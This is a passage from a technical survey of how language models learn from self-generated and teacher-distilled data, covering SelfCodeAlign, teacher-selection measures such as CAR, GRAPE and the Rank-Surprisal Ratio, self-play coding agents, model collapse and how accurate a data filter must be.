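| None | | 45.7 | 75 |
| Evol-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 97 |
| OSS-Instruct | GPT-3.5 | 61.6 | 101 |
| SelfCodeAlign's tasks | GPT-4o | 65.9 | 108 |
| SelfCodeAlign's tasks | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 67.1 | 110 |

A lead of two problems could easily be due to chance, since a score near 67% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 3.7 points. The leads of 9 and 13 problems over the GPT-3.5 datasets are more convincing, but they may come partly from better tasks.

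The comparison with GPT-4o also gave CodeQwen an advantage. CodeQwen wrote several answers to each task and kept one that passed its tests, whereas GPT-4o wrote a single untested answer. In the smaller experiment with 37,000 functions, testing raised the score with CodeQwen's answers from 61.6 to 65.2, a gain three times as large as the lead over GPT-4o. Without tests, CodeQwen's answers would probably have scored below GPT-4o's. Testing might have improved GPT-4o's answers too, though they probably contained fewer errors.

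The choice of tasks may also have helped CodeQwen. The pipeline had dropped every task on which none of CodeQwen's answers passed, so training on GPT-4o's answers could not teach it the tasks it could not do. Different training settings probably did not decide the result, because the team used the learning rate it had found to work best for each kind of data. That rate was half as high for a model's own data.

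Wei and colleagues take the result as a sign that a weaker model can supply better answers if more computation goes into checking them. The experiment supports this better than the stronger claim that CodeQwen is as good a teacher as GPT-4o.

### Five models trained on each other's data

The team also ran the whole pipeline with five base models and trained them on each other's data. Each column of the table shows one student's HumanEval+ scores, with its score before training in brackets and its score with its own data in bold. A dash marks a combination they did not report.

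| Author of the data | StarCoder2-3B (27.4) | Llama-3-8B (29.3) | StarCoder2-15B (37.8) | DeepSeek-Coder-33B (44.5) | CodeQwen1.5-7B (45.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | **35.4** | – | – | – | 48.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.1 | **42.7** | – | – | 54.9 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 39.0 | 40.2 | **55.5** | – | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 42.1 | 41.5 | 53.0 | **65.9** | 59.1 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 40.2 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 62.2 | **65.2** |

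Wei and colleagues conclude that a model may learn more from its own data than from a slightly stronger model's, but learns more from a clearly stronger teacher's. StarCoder2-3B scored 35.4 with its own data, 34.1 with Llama-3-8B's and 42.1 with DeepSeek-Coder-33B's. Each of the first four models solved two to six more problems with its own data than with data from the next model up. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all four are in the same direction.

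The table does not show, however, how much stronger a teacher must be to count as "clearly stronger". DeepSeek-Coder-33B started 15 points ahead of Llama-3-8B, yet Llama did slightly better with its own data than with DeepSeek's. StarCoder2-15B started only 10 points ahead of StarCoder2-3B, yet the smaller model did better with the larger one's data than with its own. The two StarCoder2 models are from the same family, so the larger one's answers may have suited the smaller one better.

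Each model wrote its own tasks and answers, and the datasets ranged from about 11,000 examples for Llama to 16,000 for CodeQwen. The differences between rows therefore reflect the tasks and the amount of data as well as answer quality.

Even data from a much weaker model helped a little. CodeQwen's score rose from 45.7 to 48.8 after training on data from StarCoder2-3B, which had scored 27.4.

### What failing answers teach

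The most revealing experiment changed only which of CodeQwen's answers went into the training set:

| Answers used for training | Number | Share that passed their tests | HumanEval+ pass@1 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 45.7 | 75 |
| Failing only | 15,600 | 0% | 57.9 | 95 |
| Random | 15,600 | 24% | 61.6 | 101 |
| Random | 27,700 | 24% | 61.6 | 101 |
| Passing only | 15,600 | 100% | 65.2 | 107 |

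Training on failing answers alone gave 12.2 of the 19.5 points gained, or 20 of the 32 extra problems, so much of the gain probably came from learning the format, as it did when GPT-3 trained on its own flawed answers. The other 7.3 points came from using passing answers instead of failing ones. Training on 27,700 untested answers gave the same score as training on 15,600, so adding more did not make up for the lack of a filter.

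Results on other benchmarks also suggest that format mattered a lot. Tuning on all 74,000 examples raised CodeQwen's score by 21.4 points on HumanEval+, but by only 6.7 on data-science tasks, 1.6 on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and 0.6 on code editing. Alibaba's official chat version, whose tuning data are not public, scored higher on all four, by 10.6 points on HumanEval+.

Some of the failing answers were probably correct, though, because the model's tests can be wrong. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programmers review model-written tests for 300 Python answers, and the programmers judged only 21% of the tests both correct and complete. Of the answers that failed the model-written tests, 49% passed tests written by junior programmers. If CodeQwen's tests were similarly unreliable, the model trained on the "failing only" set also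 learned from some correct answers.

Self-written tests can also miss mistakes. In one *SelfCodeAlign* example, the task is to count the non-overlapping occurrences of "aba" in "abababa", and the answer given is 3. The right answer is 2, because the middle occurrence overlaps the other two. The model's program counts overlapping occurrences and its test checks for 3, so the program passes.

Later projects tried to improve the tests or replace them. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (2025) trains a model on both its passing programs and the tests they passed, to improve at writing both. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) replaces tests with formal verification. The model writes a precise specification, then a program with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a computer checks the proof. A program that violates its specification cannot enter the training data, but the specification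 still has to describe something worth learning.

Two later experiments measured the value of correct answers more directly. Gureja and colleagues trained a 7B base model from Cohere on answers to 41,000 problems, using a passing answer to each problem in one run and a failing one in another. The model trained on passing answers scored 3 points higher on average across several benchmarks. Both runs also included 70,000 good public examples, which may have reduced the difference.

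Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, started with Qwen3-4B, which they had already trained on 300 correct solutions to programming problems. They then trained it on 1,300 of its own answers, and varied how many of the tests those answers had passed:

| Answers used for training | Change in pass@1, in points |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | +5.15 |
| Passed at least half, but not all | +2.11 |
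| Valid code that failed at least one test | −0.10 |

Here failing answers did not help. The model had probably already learned the format from the 300 correct solutions, so it had little left to learn from failing ones. This fits the idea that most of what CodeQwen learned from failing answers was format.

With a strict filter, the gains can also accumulate over several rounds. Zhou and colleagues had a 14B model write complete video games and kept only those that started without errors. After three rounds of generating, filtering and retraining, the share of its games that started without errors rose from 8.8% to 42.2% on types of game it had not trained on. When the first-round filter accepted almost everything, the gain disappeared.

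### Training without a check

Yet a model can improve at code by training on its own answers even if they aren't tested. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had six models each write one answer to each of about 10,000 contest problems. They removed only empty answers and single-line stubs, then trained each model on its own remaining answers. All six improved on LiveCodeBench, by 2.1 to 12.9 points. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, rising from 42.4 to 55.3.

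The method depends on how the model samples its answers. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probability p(v) of each possible next token v to

p_T(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T)

At T = 2, a token that was 100 times as likely as another becomes only 10 times as likely. The sampler can also truncate the distribution, excluding the least likely tokens. Training on such samples builds the changed probabilities into the model.

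Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the second use of a variable's name, only one token is right. At a "fork", such as the start of a function, several choices could lead to a good solution. A high temperature helps the model explore at forks but causes errors at locks. Training on truncated samples removes most of the unlikely tokens while leaving several good options at forks, so the model can use a higher temperature with fewer errors at locks.

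Changing the temperature alone did not have the same effect. At its best setting, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 43.5, nearly 12 points below the trained model. The team searched for good settings on LiveCodeBench itself, which may have inflated the headline result, but the gain on an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems was still 8.5 points.

In a stress test, they raised the temperature to 2 and turned off truncation when generating the training data. About 62% of the resulting answers contained no usable code, and many turned into gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score to 48.1. That gain is unlikely to come from correct programs in the training data, which supports the explanation based on token probabilities.

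These results are compatible with the value of filtering in *SelfCodeAlign*, because all six models had already been instruction-tuned. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare their method with training on a teacher's answers, or with the same answers after filtering. A month later, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) brought back filtering by having the model check its own synthetic data.

### Agents that write their own bugs

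Recent work applies self-generated data to coding agents, which edit whole software projects and run commands. In Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, one model introduces bugs into real projects and then learns to repair them. It has to find out how to run each project's tests by itself. Its reward for a valid bug is

r = 1 − 1.8s, for 0 < s < 1

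where s is the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that every attempt or no attempt repairs earns −0.8, and an invalid one earns −1. The model therefore earns the most for bugs that are hard but possible to fix.

Training on its own tasks raised a Meta coding model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software issues. Throughout training, it did better than the same model trained on issues and tests that people had written or selected. The comparison shows that a model's own tasks can be better for training than human ones, but it did not include a stronger teacher model.

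*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added that comparison. The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct and the teacher was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model of similar size. The training did not include TerminalBench, which tests work on the command line.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Student's own bugs and repairs | 29.1 | 13.1 |
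| Teacher's repairs of other synthetic bugs | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| Student's own bugs, with some repairs by the teacher | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| *SWE-growth* | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| The teacher itself | 38.5 | 42.1 |

Teacher data worked better than the student's own data on SWE-bench Pro but worse on TerminalBench, where it lowered the score. The student's own data raised the SWE-bench Pro score by only 1.4 points, about as much as scores vary between evaluation runs. That gain was also much smaller than the 7.8 points in the Meta experiment, perhaps because Liang and colleagues started with only 101 software issues and used a different model.

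They also found a reason the student learned so little alone. Its reinforcement learning compared four attempts at the same bug, so the student learned nothing when all four failed or all four succeeded. In a trial with 63 groups of attempts, all four failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in 3, leaving 13 to learn from. The teacher fixed the bug at least once in 17 of the 47 cases where the student had always failed.

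*SWE-growth* therefore uses the teacher mainly where the student is stuck. If the student fails all four attempts at a bug and the teacher succeeds in at least two of its own, the student trains on the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and reinforcement learning uses the bugs it now repairs sometimes but less often than the teacher. The resulting model was the best of the trained students on both benchmarks, though it remained well behind its teacher.

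## Twenty teachers compared: why the strongest is not always the best

In *SelfCodeAlign*, some small models learned more from their own data than from a slightly stronger model's. Xu and colleagues compared twenty teachers for chat and found a similar pattern, in which the largest model in a family was often a worse teacher than a smaller one. They attribute this to fit, meaning how probable a teacher's answers are under the student before training. Later experiments support this explanation best when the teachers are about equally capable.

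### Larger teachers in the same family

Nineteen of the teachers were open chat models from six families, and each answered the same 100,000 Magpie instructions. The five students had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. A student's score is the mean of its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard. The table shows the average score of the five students for each teacher, with the teacher's size in brackets.

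| Teacher family | Smallest teacher | Middle sizes | Largest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 4.9 (3.8B) | 5.1 (7B) | 3.7 (14B) |
| Gemma 2 | 9.3 (2B) | 11.4 (9B) | 10.5 (27B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.3 (8B) | 6.6 (70B) | 6.5 (405B) |
| Qwen2 | 1.6 (1.5B) | 6.6 (7B) | 5.2 (72B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 9.0 (3B) | 9.7 (7B), 9.0 (14B), 9.2 (32B) | 12.2 (72B) |

Xu and colleagues call this pattern the Larger Models' Paradox. The pattern is clear in Phi-3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, but the two large Llama 3.1 models effectively tied, and the largest Qwen2.5 model was the best teacher of all. The sixth family, Llama 3, had only two teachers, and the larger one taught better. Chance probably does not explain the clear cases. The team trained one student on four different samples of 80,000 instructions, and its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.4.

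The paradox weakened with a larger student. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher with Gemma-2-27B's answers (25.0) than with Gemma-2-9B's (24.0), but it still scored lower with answers from the 405B Llama than with those from the 70B one.

Students also tended to do better with teachers from their own family. Qwen2.5-3B, like Gemma-2-2B, did best with its own chat version, scoring 19.8 with that model's answers and 18.8 with Qwen2.5-72B's. But a model from the same family is a good teacher only if its answers are good. Qwen2-1.5B scored only 1.8 with its own chat version's answers, its second-lowest result with any teacher, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.3 with its own chat version's answers, compared with 31.0 with Qwen2.5-72B's.

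### GPT-4's low score

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, the twentieth teacher, in a separate experiment. That experiment used another set of 100,000 instructions, some written by people and some by models, and one student model, Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B.

| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 13.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.91 |
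| Llama-3-70B | 8.62 |
| GPT-4 | 5.72 |

GPT-4's shorter answers may have lowered its student's scores, especially on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction in this experiment. But answer length may not explain most of the gap, which was nearly as large in the length-controlled scores. A cleaner test would have every teacher write answers of similar length. The experiment also measured only chat, so it does not show that GPT-4 is a poor teacher of mathematics or programming.

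### Predicting the best teacher

Training a student on every possible teacher's data is expensive, so Xu and colleagues looked for a way to rank teachers beforehand. Their Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR) combines the quality of a teacher's answers with their fit:

CAR(D, θ) = r(D) / (1 + β · L(D, θ))

Here r(D) is the average score that a reward model gives the answers in dataset D, L(D, θ) is their average loss under the untrained student θ, and β, which the team set to 3, controls how much the loss matters. Suppose one teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and another's have a reward of 9 and a loss of 0.7. The first teacher's CAR is 10/4 = 2.5 and the second's is 9/3.1 = 2.9, so the second ranks higher despite its lower reward.

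To test the formula, they compared its ranking of the teachers with the ranking by students' actual scores, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of teachers and d is the difference between a teacher's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical. These are the averages over the five students:

| What the prediction uses | Rank correlation |
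|---|---|
| CAR | 0.89 |
| Reward model's score alone | 0.87 |
| Length of the answers | 0.59 |
| Perplexity of the answers under the student | 0.43 |

The reward model accounted for almost all of the correlation. Adding fit raised it by only 0.02, and with a weaker reward model, adding fit lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.798. But reward alone cannot explain the paradox, because it rose with the teacher's size in every family except Phi-3. Fit may help explain why a 9B model taught better than the 27B model in the same family, but the quality of the answers predicts the overall ranking much better.

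### GRAPE: choosing the most probable answer

CAR scores a teacher's whole dataset. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used fit to choose individual answers instead. Their method, GRAPE, has three steps:

1. Collect several answers to each instruction, from existing datasets or from new requests to several models.
2. Compute the probability of each answer under the untrained student, and keep the most probable one.
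3. Train the student on the chosen answers in the usual way.

Just, Ko and Jia (2025), in *The Signal is in the Steps*, write the score for an answer y of m tokens as

fit(y | x) = (1/m) · Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

where x is the instruction and y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. Dividing by m keeps the score from favouring short answers. Scoring takes one pass through the student for each answer and no training.

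In the main test, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 instructions on programming, mathematics and logic. Six models, including Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, wrote new answers, and the team discarded the wrong ones. The table gives each student's average over nine scores on programming and mathematics tests. The training sets all had the same number of answers, except the tripled one.

| Student | Original dataset's answers | 405B teacher's answers | Three times as many random answers | GRAPE |
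|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE beat the strongest teacher by 2.7 to 13.8 points and the tripled data by 3.6 to 17.3. Both of the largest leads were with the Qwen student, and they may come partly from a better teacher rather than from choosing answer by answer. The pool included answers from Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of that student, and no run in the comparison used that teacher's answers alone.

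A test with one teacher avoids this problem. Qwen2.5-72B wrote ten answers to each instruction, and Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the most probable ones. Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate was 28.1, compared with 25.8 when it was trained on the same teacher's answers without selection. The raw win rate rose much more, from 24.3 to 33.1, so part of that gain probably came from longer answers.

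GRAPE also worked on existing data. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.03 million answers to 350,400 instructions from the training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 across six chat, knowledge, mathematics and programming scores when trained on the most probable answers, compared with 32.8 when trained on randomly chosen ones and 34.2 when trained on all 1.03 million.

### Why the best fit is not the student's own answers

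GRAPE borrows an idea from on-policy training, in which a model learns from outputs sampled from its current version. Taken to its limit, the student would learn only from its own answers, which fit it best. Zhang and colleagues advise against this for a base model, which is not yet good at answering. They warn that its own samples can reinforce its biases and add no new knowledge.

They tested something close to this by tuning a base model on the original dataset, having the tuned model answer the dataset's questions, and training a fresh copy of the base model on those answers. This copy scored lower than the model trained on the original answers: 28.4 against 32.7 for Mistral-7B, 29.4 against 36.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 15.1 against 20.3 for Llama-3.2-3B.

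Zhang and colleagues blame the lower diversity of the self-written answers. The tuned copy may also have made more mistakes than the models it had learned from. After CodeQwen filtered its own answers with tests, training on them had worked about as well as training on GPT-4o's, so the warning applies most clearly to student answers that haven't been checked well.

### Fit in long reasoning

Choosing the most probable answer works less well when the candidates are long solutions by different teachers. Just and colleagues first confirmed that it works when all the solutions come from one teacher. They divided QwQ-32B's correct solutions into thirds by their probability under the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on the most probable third raised the student's average on mathematics tests from 35.3% to 38.2%, while training on the least probable third lowered it to 32.0%, even though those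 solutions were also correct.

They then compared QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's solutions were the most probable under the student but produced the worst results. When the team pooled the three teachers' solutions and chose one for each problem, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 63.2% after training on the most probable solutions and 65.1% after training on randomly chosen ones.

The likely cause is repetition. In one solution, the teacher wrote the answer 177 three times. The student gave the last digit a probability of 16% the first time, but 90% the second and 99.99% the third, because it could then copy the number from earlier in the text. A solution that keeps restating its results therefore scores as familiar even if its reasoning is unfamiliar to the student. Just and colleagues fixed this by scoring each step given only the question and a few preceding steps. Training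 on solutions chosen this way raised the 32B student's score to 72.6%.

A model may also learn little from solutions that are very familiar to it. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had eleven teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Surprisal is the average negative log-probability per token, so a low value means a good fit.

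| Teacher | Surprisal | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 42.7 |

The student learned most from moderately surprising solutions. Across all five students, the teacher's own test score had an average rank correlation of 0.23 with the results, while surprisal had one of 0.49.

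Yang and colleagues got 0.86 with a measure they call the Rank-Surprisal Ratio:

RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

A token has rank 1 if it is the student's most probable choice, rank 2 if it is the second most probable, and so on. A lower ratio is better. A token that the student ranks first with a probability of 90% has a ratio of about 9.5 (1 divided by 0.105). A token in 50th place with a probability of 1% has a ratio of about 10.9, but one in second place with a probability of 10% has a ratio of only 0.9. A solution therefore scores well if the student would be unlikely to write it but still ranks its tokens near the top.

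The ratio also worked for choosing single solutions. With 33 candidates per problem, Qwen3-14B averaged 70.2 after training on random solutions, 73.4 on the least surprising and 78.6 on those with the lowest ratio. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method closer to GRAPE, which selects solutions that are both correct and probable under the student.

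### Choosing among correct answers

A strong teacher usually makes fewer errors, which could hide any disadvantage of its style. In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by comparing nine teachers only on questions that all nine answered correctly. Even then, the teachers with the highest test scores did not consistently produce the best students.

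Their method, student-centric answer selection, estimates how much an answer would change the student's parameters during training. Computing the actual change (the gradient) for every candidate would be slow, so they approximate its size with

cost = (1 − λ) · a² · ‖μ_A‖² + λ · a · q · (μ_A · μ_Q)

where a and q are the average surprisal of the answer and of the question. The vectors μ_A and μ_Q are averages of the student's internal representations of their tokens, and λ balances the two terms. The cost is low when the answer has a good fit. It also falls when the answer's tokens have varied representations, because their effects on the parameters then add up less.

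For each question, the method ranks the correct answers by cost and picks one at random from the lowest fifth. The team ran three rounds, recomputing the costs with the updated student each time. They used answers from thirty teachers for mathematics and ten answers from a single teacher for each chat instruction.

Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters averaged 24.2, 52.4 and 60.3 over six tests. These scores were each about three points higher than with the best competing method, GRACE, a gradient-based score from *In Good GRACEs* (2025). Using surprisal without the internal representations gave weaker results, which again suggests that fit alone is not enough. The main comparison does not include randomly chosen answers, so it does not show how much selection helped.

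The two 2026 papers reach different conclusions about which measure is best. Hu and colleagues found that the Rank-Surprisal Ratio did much worse than GRACE with the 7B student (46.9 against 56.8), whereas Yang and colleagues had found that it did much better. Yang's student models were base models learning from long reasoning, while Hu's were already instruction-tuned and learned from solutions of at most 4,096 tokens. A measure that predicts well in one setting may therefore fail in another.

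### Removing what the teacher learned in pretraining

Another approach changes how the teacher writes. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, start from the finding in *The False Promise* that students pick up a teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. They argue that knowledge the student cannot absorb is only noise in the training data.

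Their method compares the teacher's chat version with its own base model. At each position it chooses the token v with the highest score

s(v) = log p_chat(v) − log p_base(v)

A token with a probability of 50% in both versions scores 0. One with 30% in the chat version and 3% in the base model scores 2.3, so the method ranks it higher. To avoid nonsense, the method excludes tokens whose probability in the chat version is below a set fraction of the top token's. The answers should then contain more of what the teacher learned in tuning and less of what it learned before.

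Ichinose and colleagues paired each of three teachers with each of three students, using the same 250,333 user instructions. Training on answers the teacher produced with contrastive decoding, rather than on its ordinary answers, raised the score on WildBench, a chat test based on real users' requests, for all nine pairs, by 3.6 points on average. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose for eight pairs but fell from 47.9 to 44.1 for Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B as its teacher. Results on MT-Bench were mixed.

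Better answers do not seem to explain the gains, since a model judge graded the two kinds of answer about equally. There is also some indirect evidence that the method isolates the effects of tuning. When Olmo 3's base model was trained on its chat version's answers, contrastive decoding made the parameter changes more similar to those from Olmo's own post-training, but only slightly, with cosine similarity rising from 0.13 to 0.15. All three tests use model judges, so they cannot show whether the students lost factual accuracy.

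These results are hard to explain by fit. In one of the nine pairs, Qwen3-8B taught its own base model, so the method favoured tokens to which the student assigned relatively low probability. The student's WildBench score still rose from 60.2 to 63.2. As in Yang's experiments, some unfamiliarity seems to help if the text is plausible to a capable model.

### When ability outweighs fit

Fit matters most when the teachers are otherwise similar. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the stronger programmer, on their own data and on each other's. Both models scored lower on a programming benchmark with the other's data than with their own. The 8B model lost 1.9 points despite learning from the stronger programmer, and the 30B model lost 2.8.

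A teacher that is much more capable than the alternative can produce a better student. StarCoder2-3B learned more from DeepSeek-Coder-33B than from itself, and Llama-3.1-8B scored more than twice as high when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's answers as when trained on those of its own chat version. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning. When three teachers answered the same OpenThoughts questions, the strongest, a newer version of DeepSeek-R1, produced the best student and QwQ-32B produced the weakest. In Yang's experiments, however, four of the five students did better with QwQ-32B as their teacher than with DeepSeek-R1.

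How much a student learns from a strong teacher may depend on what the student already knows. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students tended to learn better from small teachers and large students from large ones. But a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics gained more from a large teacher's solutions than a general model of the same size did. A student that learns poorly from a strong teacher may therefore lack the background to follow its solutions, which simpler wording alone would not fix.

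A stronger teacher can also be worse in pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that distillation from Mistral Small 3.1 worked better there than distillation from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. During instruction tuning, however, a preference-tuned version of Medium 3 was always a better teacher than a version without preference tuning.

A small trial can help in choosing a teacher. Yang and colleagues needed only 200 solutions from each teacher to rank the teachers about as well as with 5,000. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) avoids full solutions by having each teacher rephrase a sample of questions and measuring the student's loss on the new wording. The teachers whose wording gave the lowest loss produced the best students. Because the teachers only reword the questions, this measures how familiar their language is to the student without rewarding repetitive solutions.

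## Verification experiments: how accurate the filter must be

Most of the successful self-generated datasets went through a filter, though some filters, such as Humpback's grader, were often wrong. Since 2024, several teams have studied how many mistakes a filter can make before its data stop helping. That limit depends on how much more often the filter accepts right answers than wrong ones, and on whether a model can learn to trigger the filter's mistakes.

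### Model collapse

A model trained on another model's output also learns that model's errors. If its own output then trains a third model, the errors can build up. Researchers call this model collapse, but define it differently. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) uses the term whenever a model trained on generated data does worse than the model that generated the data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a loss of variety over repeated rounds.

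A bell curve shows how variety disappears. Suppose a program draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution, estimates the mean and variance, draws 100 new numbers from the estimated distribution, and repeats the process. Each sample tends to miss some rare values, and later rounds have no way to recover them. Over many rounds the variance shrinks to zero. If the program keeps all the earlier numbers and adds the new ones, the variance instead settles, on average, at this fraction of its original value:

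sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where n is the number of values drawn in each round. For n = 100 the fraction is 98%, so keeping the original data prevents the collapse in this simple case.

A generator's output contains only what the generator already had. Filtering is another way to add information, which can come from an answer key, a test or another model.

### The breakdown point

Feng and colleagues worked out how good the filter has to be in a simple case. A generator sorts examples into two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A filter keeps a share φ of the right examples and a share ψ of the wrong ones. The breakdown point is

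p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

With unlimited data, a student trained on the kept examples matches the best possible classifier if p is below p*, but learns the exact opposite of the right labels if p is above it.

The breakdown point is the error rate at which the kept data are half right and half wrong. The filter keeps (1 − p)φ right examples and pψ wrong ones, as shares of everything generated. The right ones are in the majority if

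(1 − p)φ > pψ

which rearranges to p < φ/(φ + ψ), and φ/(φ + ψ) equals p*.

Suppose the generator is wrong 60% of the time, and the filter keeps 90% of the right examples and 30% of the wrong ones. The breakdown point is 1/(1 + 0.3/0.9) = 0.75, which is above the generator's error rate of 0.6, so the student succeeds. Out of 100 examples, the filter keeps 36 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so two thirds of the kept data is right. Without a filter, right and wrong examples are kept at the same rate and the breakdown point is 0.5, so the same generator would produce a student that is always wrong.

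The breakdown point depends only on the ratio of ψ to φ. A filter that keeps 9% of the right examples and 3% of the wrong ones has the same breakdown point as one that keeps 90% and 30%, but it needs ten times as many generated examples to yield the same amount of data. Humpback's second-round grader kept 44% of the good web pairs and about 10% of the bad ones, which gives a breakdown point of 0.81. It only just passed, because about 80% of the pairs were bad.

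The theorem makes idealised assumptions: the student is a linear classifier, each class forms a roughly bell-shaped cloud of points, the error rates are the same for both classes, and the filter judges each example independently. It also assumes unlimited data, which let the student average out the errors that remain. Because there are only two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label. Wrong answers to an open question can differ from one another, so the right answer can be the most common even when most answers are wrong.

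In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that filters with higher breakdown points produced better students even when data was limited. With a weak filter, the student did best at about 10,000 examples and got worse with more.

### Matrix eigenvalues and news summaries

To test filtering on a harder task, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. When the model chose the most probable token at each step, 20.2% of its answers were right. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the most probable candidate was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model's probabilities were not a reliable way to pick out the right answer.

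The team then trained new transformers on the generated answers. Even with 10 million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original data, the student did worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The team also tested filters that kept every right answer and some of the wrong ones. With these filters, students began to beat the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65.

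The generator is right 20.2% of the time, so its error rate is about 0.8, roughly 0.15 above the breakdown point of 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe the two as close, as the theorem would predict. At that breakdown point, roughly two thirds of the kept answers would still be wrong, so the student apparently did not need most of them to be right.

Outside the two-class case, the kept data may not need a majority of right answers. If a student reproduces the mix of answers it trains on, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by φ/ψ. If the generator is wrong 90% of the time, the filter from the earlier example raises the share of right answers from 10% to 25%, so the student is better than the generator even though most of the kept data are wrong.

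For news summarisation, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the team compared four ways to choose which summaries to train on:

| Method of selection | Result |
|---|---|
| Most words in common with the human summary | Better than the generator in every test |
| Most probable under Llama 2 itself | Better than the generator |
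| Most probable under a fine-tuned Llama 3 | About the same as random selection |
| Random | Worse than the generator with equal data, nearly equal with more |

Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but selected worse training data. The breakdown points, which Feng and colleagues estimated by comparing the selected summaries with the human ones, correctly predicted this. The team suggests that Llama 2 chose summaries that were easy for it to learn, while Llama 3's probabilities were less closely related to the quality of Llama 2's writing.

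Llama 2's success is consistent with the eigenvalue model's failure. The eigenvalue model had to choose among answers to the same question, while Llama 2 wrote one summary per article and chose among articles. Llama 2 had not trained on most of these articles, so the new ones added information themselves.

### The generation-verification gap

Self-filtering assumes that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this with the generation-verification gap:

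gap(f, g) = U(f filtered by g) − U(f)

Here model f writes the answers, model g grades them, and U is the average score. If 53% of a model's answers are right and 60% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is 7 points. The gap is positive if the grades correlate positively with correctness on every question.

The team sampled 128 answers to each question from base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. In one method of grading, they used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned about the answer before giving a verdict. These are some of the results for Qwen1.5 models grading their own answers on GSM8K:

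| Model size | Accuracy before filtering | Gap with one-word grading | Gap with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.31 | −1.42 | −0.02 |
| 7B | 53.17 | 7.42 | 4.07 |
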